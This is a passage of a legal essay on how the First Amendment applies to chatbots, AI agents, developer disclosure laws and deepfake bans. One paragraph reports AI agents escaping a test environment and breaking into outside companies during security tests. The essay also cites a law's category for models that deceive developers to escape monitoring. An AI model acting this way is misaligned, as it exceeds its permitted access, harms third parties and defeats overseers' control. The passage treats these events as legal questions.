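Character Technologies replied that the First Amendment barred the whole suit. It cited earlier cases in which families had blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons & Dragons. "The medium makes no difference," its lawyer wrote, as quoted by Courthouse News. The company also argued that the suit would deny its users their right to receive speech.

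On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway ruled on the defendants' request to dismiss the case. Neither side had produced evidence yet, so she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. She agreed that the company could raise its users' rights, much as a beer seller had challenged a law on behalf of young male customers, but it still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. Conway thought the company had listed other protected media, such as video games, without explaining how a chatbot resembled them. She wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech." She found the output closer to Barrett's example of the AI tool and said she was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech "at this stage".

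Conway left open whether the models' output is speech, although Courthouse News reported that she had said the models "are not speech". TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, had argued in a brief that the court needed a factual record before it could decide. Conway did say in a footnote that a chatbot is not a person with constitutional rights. She cited a decision about a talking cat, which the National Constitution Center describes in *Lawsuit Analyzes First Amendment Protection for AI Chatbots in Civil Case*.

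Another part of the ruling may be more useful to legislators. Conway let the product liability claims proceed only where they concerned the app's design, not the ideas its characters expressed. Garcia had complained that the app did not check ages, gave users no way to exclude indecent content, and made its characters stutter and say "uhm" like people. Barthold objects that a chatbot exists to talk, and that a book is a product too. That objection is stronger against the complaint about how the characters talk, which is arguably part of what they express, than against the complaint about age checks, which apply before the conversation begins.

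Legislators can follow the same approach and regulate features that do not depend on what a chatbot says. *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, recommends that states require accounts and age verification for every chatbot. Thayer expects such rules to face only intermediate scrutiny even if the First Amendment applies, because they cover all chatbots regardless of subject. That is plausible, but the rulings on social media show that courts still disagree about age checks where most of the material is lawful for children.

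No higher court reviewed Conway's ruling. A federal defendant usually cannot appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains, and the parties settled in January 2026. Her order does not bind other judges, so a company with a better brief might persuade another judge. Other courts may also disagree with her decision to let the company raise its users' rights. In the Ohio case, the appeals court later refused to let NetChoice do the same for young social media users. If courts extend that refusal to AI companies, users may have to bring the listener's argument themselves.

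### Rulings and lawsuits since Garcia

By early December 2026 no appeals court appears to have decided whether a chatbot's output is speech. Lower courts have differed. A Georgia state court suggested in 2025 that the output could be expressive, according to Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* (2025). Barrett's questions have influenced cases about social media, and the Ninth Circuit drew on them in 2025 when it let most of California's law on addictive feeds stand. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Jose went further and protected platforms when they block speech but not when they recommend it, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which strongly criticized the decision. If other courts apply the same distinction to AI, a model's refusals might get more protection than its answers.

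The next ruling may come from a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A widow says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI answered that it could not have known what he intended and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. She has asked the court to reject a First Amendment defense as well, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate suits that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI on October 14, 2026. Many of their claims resemble those that states had brought against Meta.

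Courts may resolve some of these cases without deciding whether AI output is speech, since they can often rule on other grounds. In July 2026 a court ordered Google to defend a suit over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Defamation has never had full First Amendment protection, so such a suit could succeed even if AI output is speech.

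### What an AI agent says and what it does

A hypothetical AI assistant answers questions, drafts texts and works as an agent, carrying out tasks on other computers. One user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin, and the assistant correctly warns that the combination can cause dangerous bleeding.

The invented state law on medicines would require the assistant to refuse. If the assistant's answer is speech, the law would probably fail strict scrutiny, because it forbids accurate warnings along with bad advice. Calling the answer medical treatment would not save the law, since Colorado made that argument in *Chiles* and lost. If no one is speaking, the law would almost certainly stand. The state has reason to worry about bad advice. In a case described in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor says that ChatGPT's bad advice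 led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

The same user then asks for an essay against a rent-control measure, changes a few lines and posts it. The two views mostly agree here. The user has adopted the essay, so a state could no more ban it than ban a pamphlet by a hired writer. They would disagree if the assistant wrote and posted a thousand such essays without anyone reading them first. By the reasoning of Salib and the Knight Institute's essay, there would be no speaker, while Barthold would still defend the public's right to read them.

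Next the user tells the assistant to buy toilet paper. The assistant sends text to a store's website, but that text completes a sale. The Supreme Court has long held that the government can forbid an act even when people carry it out with words, which is why companies cannot defend price-fixing as protected speech. A state could therefore require an assistant to get its user's approval before spending more than $100.

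Even Barthold, whose view of protection is about as broad as any, accepts rules of this kind. He writes that a state can regulate an AI company's cybersecurity and data practices and ban the use of a model for racial discrimination in hiring, but he objects to rules about what the model says. Someone can believe that every sentence a chatbot writes is protected and still support strict limits on what an agent may buy, delete or break into.

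The harder problem with agents is deciding who acted. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site and then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, passed in 1986. At a hearing in June 2026, one judge said the law was "not really built" for AI and asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia.

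On August 4 the Ninth Circuit lifted an order that had kept Perplexity's AI assistant off Amazon. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court thought the user, not Perplexity, had probably accessed Amazon's computers. In a passage quoted by Techdirt, the court said the assistant could not break the law because it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals. But they said they were not creating a general law of AI agents, according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog. The decision depended on the wording of one statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress can change.

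In July 2026, news emerged that one of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three companies during security tests. Techdirt reports that experts generally think neither OpenAI nor Anthropic probably committed a crime, because the hacking law requires intentional access and no person had decided to break in. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the companies might count as the users of their own agents, but that would not make the access intentional. Congress might want to close this gap, which the First Amendment did not create. It could make companies legally responsible for break-ins by agents they failed to control, and the companies would have little basis for a free-speech defense.

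A rule about training would be harder to classify. A chatbot that shows a computer security student code for exploiting a flaw in a hospital's network is providing information, while an agent that runs the code is breaking into the network. A ban on running the code regulates only the act. A law requiring developers to train their models never to write such code would also prevent the chatbot from showing it to the student, and Barthold's argument would apply to that part of the law. The state could reply that its concern is what the code does. Courts accepted that argument when they upheld the federal ban on distributing tools that break copy protection.

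## Laws that make AI developers disclose information

States that want binding rules for the largest AI developers have mostly required them to publish or report information. California acted first with SB 53 in September 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. These laws compel speech whether or not a chatbot's output counts as speech, because a company's report about its own model is plainly the company's speech.

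### Why states chose disclosure

Disclosure requirements are the binding rules closest to the light-touch tradition. A developer can still build and release the model it wants, and no state agency has to work out how to make it safe. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) calls such requirements "the lightest touch mode of regulation available" in a court brief defending one of them.

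Stricter bills were vetoed or weakened. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating an amendment, which became law in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced most of the original with text close to California's law.

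Companies also had less reason to fight disclosure laws, because they already disclosed some information voluntarily. In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature noted that the major developers published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough.

### Three tests for compelled disclosure

The outcome of a court challenge to a disclosure law often depends on whether the judge applies strict scrutiny, the usual test for compelled speech, or one of two less demanding tests for commercial speech.

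Courts apply an intermediate test to limits on truthful advertising. The test is called *Central Hudson*, after a 1980 case in which the Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on an electric utility's advertisements promoting the use of electricity.

The *Zauderer* test, which covers "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements about a seller's own product or service, is even easier for a law to pass. An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. In 1985 the Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose those costs, because a seller has little constitutional interest in withholding facts about a service. Most disclosure laws survive once a court applies *Zauderer*, according to *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026).

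In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court limited that test. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them run by opponents of abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortions. Although the notice was true, the Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own and concerned abortion, which the Court called "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The Court added that it did not question health and safety warnings that courts had long accepted.

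Judges have since disagreed about how controversial a required disclosure can be. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a Berkeley rule that made shops tell customers that carrying a cell phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. People dispute the danger, but the court saw no heated political controversy. Later panels rejected cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. If scientific disagreement is enough to block a warning, a state will struggle to make AI companies warn of catastrophe, since experts disagree at least as much about that risk.

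### xAI's lawsuit over training data

California's AB 2013, passed in 2024, covers anyone who offers a generative AI system to the public in the state. Since January 1, 2026, these developers have had to post a "high-level summary" of the data they used to build the system. It must cover twelve topics, including:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
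- roughly how many data points they contain, and of what types
- whether they include copyrighted material or personal information
- when the developer collected the data, and whether any of it is synthetic, meaning that a computer generated it
- how the datasets further the system's intended purpose, and how and why the developer cleaned or modified them

Developers do not have to publish the datasets. An illustrator might learn from a summary which sources a company used and when it collected them, but the law does not expressly require a list of individual works (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

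On December 29, 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, over the state's AI model training disclosure law. The company argued that the law compelled its speech, destroyed its trade secrets and was too vague to follow. On March 4, 2026, Jesus Bernal, a federal trial judge in California, refused to issue a preliminary injunction. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reprints much of the order.

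On the speech question, Bernal first decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between competing models. Before relying on a model for medical questions, for example, someone might want to know whether the company trained it on medical data. xAI argued that California's real aim was to influence what Grok says by rooting out bias in its training data. Bernal found nothing in the law to support this. The language about bias that xAI cited came from a labor federation that had supported the bill.

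Bernal thought the summaries might well be factual and uncontroversial, but he chose *Central Hudson* over *Zauderer*, the other test for commercial speech, because the Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* outside cases of misleading advertising. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. He added that later evidence might show that they were of little use, or that the law required more disclosure than necessary. He denied the injunction because xAI had only "a distinct possibility of prevailing", which is less than the likelihood it needed, but he did not hold that the law is constitutional.

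The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and a trade secret is property that loses its value once everyone knows it. xAI called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Judge Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret. But xAI had described its secrets too generally for him to distinguish them from common industry knowledge, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. The company could try again with more detail.

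xAI argued that the law is vague because it does not define "dataset" or "data point" and its list of topics is not exhaustive. Bernal noted that the company had no trouble using "dataset" throughout its own complaint. He thought "high-level summary" was clear enough because a precise list follows it.

### The appeal

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026. As of November 28 it had not published a decision, according to Popular AI.

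xAI and California mainly disagree about which test applies. xAI wants strict scrutiny and California wants *Zauderer*, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. A broad ruling that applied strict scrutiny could put nearly any disclosure law at risk, including laws unrelated to AI. One of California's supporters told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low".

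xAI argues that commercial speech is only speech that proposes a transaction, and that a data summary proposes nothing. It adds that it has no economic reason to publish one. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology answers that no food company wants to announce how much saturated fat is in its product, yet courts treat food labels as commercial speech. This is a strong reply, because xAI's definition would expose most ingredient labels to strict scrutiny. The group also points out that xAI itself compared training data to ingredients at the hearing, when it was arguing that its data was a trade secret.

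Bernal had relied on a 2025 decision in which the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law about drug prices. xAI says that case is different because drug companies report to a state agency, while AB 2013 makes AI companies disclose information directly to the public. But Oregon publishes what it receives unless the information is a trade secret. Oregon's victory may not be final, since a request to suspend the ruling was pending at the Supreme Court in July.

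xAI's best argument concerns the two topics that require it to explain a purpose. Developers must state how their datasets further the system's intended purpose and why they cleaned the data. California's supporters see nothing controversial in this, and for removing duplicates or broken files they are surely right. But a developer may also remove posts it considers racist or sources it considers biased. Explaining those choices comes close to explaining an editorial policy, which the Ninth Circuit has said a state usually may not require.

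xAI has already posted a summary. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), which summarizes the brief for California, adds that this caused no apparent harm to its business. Anthropic and OpenAI were also working to comply, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026).

### Where facts end and opinions begin

The ruling about editorial policy came in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which Musk's social media company challenged a California law, AB 587. The law made large platforms report to the state on how they moderated certain kinds of content, including hate speech, extremism and disinformation. A trial judge applied *Zauderer* and let the law stand. The Ninth Circuit reversed, applying strict scrutiny and finding the reporting requirement probably unconstitutional. It reasoned that a platform would have to describe its practices in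 the state's terms, "implicitly opining on whether and how certain controversial categories" of content should be moderated. However, the court suggested that a state could make a platform publish its terms of service and existing moderation policies.

AB 2013 and AB 587 both concern how technology companies handle large amounts of other people's material. A company can comply with AB 2013 by reporting facts about its product, while AB 587 required companies to take a position on a disputed question. Two honest employees who check the records should agree on where a dataset came from, but they might disagree about whether a post is hate speech. X could not complete its AB 587 report without adopting some view of what counts as hate speech.

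Two other Ninth Circuit decisions extend this distinction to risk. In 2024, the court blocked a part of California's Age-Appropriate Design Code that required online services to write reports on the dangers their products posed to children, even though the reports would have gone to the attorney general in confidence. Businesses would have had to "opine on" the risk that children would see harmful content.

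The newer decision, from November 9, 2026, concerns climate change. One California law makes companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue report their greenhouse gas emissions. Another makes companies with more than $500 million publish reports on the financial risks they face from climate change. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) describes how the court divided them:

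- It let California require figures on a company's own emissions and those from the energy it buys. It treated the figures as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny.
- It blocked the requirement to report emissions by suppliers, customers and other third parties. Companies would often have to estimate these, and the court applied strict scrutiny because the figures concerned someone else's conduct.
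- It blocked the climate-risk reports under strict scrutiny too. Companies would have had to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to say how climate change should affect their plans.

The Ninth Circuit's decision on California's climate disclosure laws settles only whether the state may enforce them during the lawsuit, and either side may ask the full court to rehear the case, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). Even so, the decision is the closest precedent for a law that makes AI companies report on catastrophic risk.

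### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

The California and New York laws both apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which only very large projects reach. Companies that only use or build on someone else's model are exempt, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes. The heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027.

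The laws all define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

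The table compares SB 53 with the RAISE Act as set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| Duty | Who must comply | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Fact or judgment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a new model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | All covered developers | By the time of release | Same | Fact |
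| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All covered developers | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Mostly fact |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | Large developers | Describe the company's approach to ten topics | Describe "in detail" how it handles the same topics | Fact about company policy, built on judgments |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | Large developers | By the time of release | Same | Largely judgment |
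| Send the state summaries of risks from using models inside the company | Large developers | Normally every three months, in confidence | Same | Largely judgment |

New York also requires large developers to register. They may not develop or operate a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement, and they must pay oversight fees, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*.

A requirement to disclose basic facts about a model should be easy to defend in court, but a list of supported languages doesn't show whether the model is dangerous. Incident reports are more useful and probably almost as easy to defend, because they mostly concern questions of fact, such as whether someone died as a result of a model being stolen. One kind of incident requires judgment, because developers must report that a model deceived them to escape monitoring only if the deception shows "materially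 increased catastrophic risk".

The framework resembles the existing policies that the court in *X Corp.* suggested a state could make a platform publish. A company chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describes its own procedures. A challenger would respond that the state chose the ten topics and requires a policy on each, so the company can't stay silent about a risk it considers imaginary.

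The risk assessments are the most vulnerable to legal challenge. If a developer tests whether its model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus, the number of steps the novice completed is a fact, but deciding whether the result amounts to a "foreseeable and material risk" of mass death requires predicting what strangers will do with the model. A court could easily compare that prediction to the climate-risk reports.

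California would have several good replies. The assessments concern the developer's own product and follow a framework the developer wrote. A summary of a completed assessment is partly a statement of historical fact. Preventing mass death is also a more compelling interest than informing investors. But strict scrutiny would still require the state to show that milder measures would not work, and in the climate case the court pointed to voluntary disclosure as one such measure. A challenger could then cite the lawmakers' finding that major developers already publish frameworks, though the state could cite their finding that some report too little.

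Trade secrets are less of a problem for these laws than for AB 2013, because developers may redact them if they describe and justify what they removed. Legislators could reduce the First Amendment risk by requiring companies to publish which tests they ran and the scores, and leaving the conclusions to readers. Sokhansanj and Arnold similarly urge legislators to seek "facts rather than judgments".

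In the climate ruling, the court said California could have limited emissions directly instead of making companies write about them. By the same logic, a law that makes a developer publish its opinion of a model's dangers might be harder to defend under the First Amendment than one that makes it secure the model's files, even though disclosure is the lightest rule for a company to follow.

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have challenged SB 53 or the RAISE Act in court. Even xAI published a frontier AI framework on December 30, 2025, the day after it sued over its training data.

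## Laws that forbid harmful AI output or attach liability to it

A disclosure law lets a company offer any model. Other laws ban particular kinds of AI output or make a company pay when its product hurts someone. Most of the bans that courts have considered so far concern deepfakes, which are realistic images, videos or recordings of things that never happened.

### Election deepfakes

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, posted a parody advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. The fake Harris said she was the Democratic candidate because Joe Biden "finally exposed his senility at the debate", according to MediaPost's *Political Commentator, Lawmaker Press Challenge To Minnesota's 'Deep Fake' Ban*. Elon Musk shared the video, and Governor Newsom replied that such videos should be illegal. Newsom signed two California laws on election deepfakes that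 September, and Kohls sued immediately.

The first law, AB 2839, applied starting 120 days before an election. It banned knowingly and maliciously distributing a deceptive fake of a candidate that was likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances of winning. Anyone who received the fake could sue for damages and a court order to stop it. Parody was lawful only with a label in letters as large as the biggest text in the video, and Kohls said the label would fill his screen. The second law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label such fakes.

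In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez blocked most of California's AB 2839 in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. He applied strict scrutiny because the law was content-based, and he thought California had less restrictive options, such as answering a fake with the truth or relying on defamation law. According to FIRE's *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026), the court stressed that satire and criticism of officials are just as protected when the speaker uses new technology. Mendez rejected AB 2655 because Section 230 overrides it.

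Montana's milder 2025 law lets campaigns use AI fakes in the last 60 days before an election if they add a disclaimer. The requirement applies to ads that portray a candidate or party in order to damage their reputation or otherwise mislead voters. In September 2026 Judge Susan Watters found that the law probably violates the First Amendment, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Her order protects only the plaintiffs, former state lawmaker Dan Bartel and his political committee.

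California's law covered only negative portrayals of candidates, and Montana's was aimed mainly at them. A campaign that faked a picture of its opponent kicking a dog could break California's law, but one that faked a picture of its own candidate pulling a child from a flood could not, though both pictures deceive voters. A law that restricts attacks on politicians but not flattery looks like viewpoint discrimination, which *Chiles* treated as the worst kind of fault. It also invites the suspicion that politicians wrote it to protect themselves. A state could cover every deceptive fake of a candidate, but the law would still restrict political speech based on its content, so it might well fail anyway.

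Minnesota has had a stricter law since 2023, which makes it a crime to spread an election deepfake made without the subject's consent and intended to hurt a candidate or influence the result. Kohls and a state legislator challenged that law too, and lost. The judge ruled that Kohls had no standing, meaning no injury that would entitle him to sue, because he labels his videos as parody and they would not deceive anyone. She also thought the legislator had waited too long. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, upheld her decision in 2026. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Court Denies Preliminary Injunction Against Minnesota’s Anti-“Deepfakes” Law* (2025), warns against reading much into the judge's ruling because she did not engage with the reasoning of the California decision. Musk's company X has brought a separate First Amendment challenge to the Minnesota law,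 and FindLaw describes that case as on hold.

### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

A newer Minnesota law on sexual deepfakes, HF 1606, targets the company that supplies the tool instead of the person who uses it. At a hearing in February 2026, three women told legislators that a man they had trusted had made pornographic fakes of them and dozens of others. One of them, Molly Kelly, said a 12-year-old could now make such a picture of a classmate "in the time it takes to walk between classes". Legislators also heard an estimate that a new image tool had produced about 3 million sexualized pictures in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. The tool was xAI's Grok, according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). The bill passed by a combined vote of 197–1.

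The Minnesota Legislature's *An act relating to commerce; prohibiting access to nudification technology* bars websites and apps from letting users "nudify" a picture of an identifiable person, which means adding an intimate body part that the original did not show, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe it. The ban does not cover software that requires real technical skill, so someone can still make the same picture by hand in an image editor. Victims can sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful use.

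xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block it, first on July 31 and again on September 4. He reasoned that a company facing serious harm would not have waited almost three months to go to court. Frank called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). Then on October 2 the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold while xAI appeals, as Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Appeals judges who grant such a request normally think the challenger has some chance of winning, so the order is a mild sign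 in xAI's favor, but only a mild one.

In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office mainly argues that the law regulates a feature of a tool rather than content, so at most intermediate scrutiny applies. The office compares the law to the federal ban on tools that break copy protection. It also argues that xAI itself is not speaking and cannot assert its users' speech rights, because xAI forbids them to make these pictures and has sued some who did.

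The comparison with copy protection is weaker than it looks, because a tool that unlocks a DVD does the same thing whatever film is on the disc, while deciding whether Grok has broken Minnesota's law requires looking at what the picture shows. A court could easily call the law content-based and apply strict scrutiny. The state would then have to show that it had no less restrictive way to achieve its aim, and critics think the law is far too broad to pass that test.

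**Overbreadth.** The law's definition of "intimate part" includes the inner thigh, and Reason's *Minnesota’s nudification ban could punish people over parodies and stripped-down selfies* (2026) objects that the ban could cover a satirical picture of a politician or a user's request to see themselves in a swimsuit. The state answers that parody is exempt because the law covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe. This answers the objection for a cartoonish video, but not for a realistic one whose joke is obvious from the context. On consent, the state says that an adult who wants a nude photo can take one. This concedes that the law bans fakes the subject has agreed to, and it is hard to see whom those harm.

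Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) points out that Minnesota's Supreme Court had already shown legislators how to write such a law. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the court applied strict scrutiny and upheld a ban on sharing private sexual images. That ban applies only to someone who intentionally shares an image and knows, or should know, that the subject did not consent. It also has exceptions for purposes such as medicine and matters of public interest. HF 1606 has none of these limits. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota supported an early version of the bill but opposed the final one.

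Even so, Minnesota is in a better position than California was. The law professor Jeff Kosseff, interviewed for MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), thought xAI had strong arguments but that intimate images are much easier to regulate than political speech. The Eighth Circuit has also been willing to uphold narrow restrictions on such images. In 2014 it applied strict scrutiny and upheld the conviction of a man who had pasted a girl's face onto a pornographic picture.

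### Output that nobody intended

HF 1606 imposes strict liability, so a company can be punished without proof of fault. xAI could owe $500,000 for a picture that it had forbidden, tried to block and never knew about. In *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (2026), Kosseff suggests that the Eighth Circuit may now settle what state of mind an AI company must have before a state can hold it liable. The answer would affect many other AI laws, since developers do not want most of the harmful output their systems produce.

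Strict liability is common outside speech. For example, a dairy that sells contaminated milk can be liable however careful it was. In the 1959 bookseller case, the Supreme Court accepted such rules for food but not for books, because fear of liability leads a grocer to discard only doubtful food but leads a bookseller to remove lawful books as well.

The Court has since required some degree of fault even for speech that the Constitution does not protect. A newspaper that libels a public official is liable only if it knew the story was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and a private person who sues must normally show that the newspaper was at least careless. In 2023 the Court held that someone can be punished for making a threat only if they at least recklessly ignored the risk that others would take it as one.

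The fault requirement protects newspapers sued for libel over stories they wrote themselves, as well as booksellers who stock what others write. That weakens any argument Minnesota could make that Grok should be treated differently from a bookseller because it makes the picture itself.

The harder problem is defining fault when software produces the output. If a state had to prove that someone at xAI knew about a particular picture, it would almost never win, because the picture reaches the user in seconds and no employee looks at it. A more workable rule would hold the company liable if it knew that its tool regularly made such pictures and failed to take reasonable steps to stop it. The state may well have evidence of such knowledge. xAI says in its complaint that in 2026 alone it suspended 50,000 accounts and sent more than 70,000 reports to the national clearinghouse for child exploitation.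 The state argues in its brief that a company cannot "play the proverbial ostrich" if it is able to count the abuse.

That evidence might convince a jury that xAI was reckless, or it might show that the company policed its users strictly, but liability under HF 1606 doesn't depend on whether the company was at fault. The state also cites *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), in which the Supreme Court let film studios sue the makers of file-sharing software over what users copied. But the studios had to show that the companies meant to encourage piracy, so the case supports a law with a fault requirement better than it supports HF 1606.

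A Georgia case, *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), shows how a fault requirement works for a chatbot. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it falsely said the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. The journalist soon realized this was wrong and never published it. Walters sued for defamation and lost, partly because he could not show that OpenAI had been careless, let alone that it knew of the statement. The company had worked to reduce such errors and warned users about them. If Georgia had applied strict liability, every invented fact that damaged someone's reputation could have cost OpenAI money. But under the fault rule, a person whom a chatbot seriously defames may get nothing if the company took ordinary care.

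### The Take It Down Act

Congress passed a law on sexual deepfakes, the Take It Down Act, in 2025. The Senate approved it unanimously, the House passed it 409–2, and President Trump signed it on May 19.

The first makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. It covers AI fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from a real picture. When the subject is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended harm or caused it, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the subject is a minor.

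The second part applies to websites and apps that mainly host what users post. Since May 2026 they have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The FTC enforces this duty and can seek fines. E-mail services and internet providers are exempt.

The criminal part of the Take It Down Act resembles the Minnesota law that survived in *Casillas* and will probably survive too. Critics mostly object to the takedown duty. It imitates the copyright system but omits two safeguards for people accused of copying: a procedure for contesting a removal and a penalty for knowingly false complaints. The exception for matters of public concern does not apply to it either. A site that removes a lawful picture in good faith is immune from suit, while one that wrongly leaves a picture up risks a fine, so a small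 site with no time to investigate will probably delete whatever anyone reports. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which had campaigned for years to make sharing such images a crime, welcomed the criminal part but warned that people would misuse the takedown duty. Trump gave critics an example of possible misuse when he told Congress that he would use the law himself, because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online."

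These objections are serious, but the takedown duty at least avoids strict liability, because a site is responsible only after someone has told it about a particular image. However, the duty takes effect after the picture has spread. xAI cited the act as a milder alternative to Minnesota's ban. Minnesota replied that this was like setting out buckets in a flooding room instead of stopping the leak, and that more than half of victims do not know who made the pictures.

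| Law | What it restricts | Fault required | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 (2024) | Election deepfakes likely to harm a candidate | Knowledge and malice | Struck down under strict scrutiny |
| Montana's disclaimer law (2025) | Unlabeled AI fakes in late campaign advertising | Intent to injure a reputation or deceive voters | Blocked for one politician and his committee |
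| Minnesota's election law (2023) | Election deepfakes made without consent | Knowledge or recklessness, plus intent to hurt a candidate or sway the vote | In force; courts have not decided the free-speech question |
| Minnesota HF 1606 (2026) | Tools that make realistic intimate fakes | None | On hold during xAI's appeal |
| Take It Down Act (2025) | Publishing intimate images without consent; ignoring a removal request | Knowledge for publishers; a valid request for platforms | In force |

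### Why Section 230 may not protect chatbots

Most harm from AI falls under no special statute, and the people affected rely on ordinary lawsuits. A social media company can usually use Section 230 to end a suit over a user's post, but an AI company probably cannot do the same for text its chatbot wrote.

Section 230 does not protect a company that helped to create the harmful information. ChatGPT generated the false embezzlement charge against Walters, which no user or website had supplied. Justice Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 hearing that AI-written text goes beyond what Section 230 protects. Cox and Wyden, who wrote the section, have said they never meant it to cover such text.

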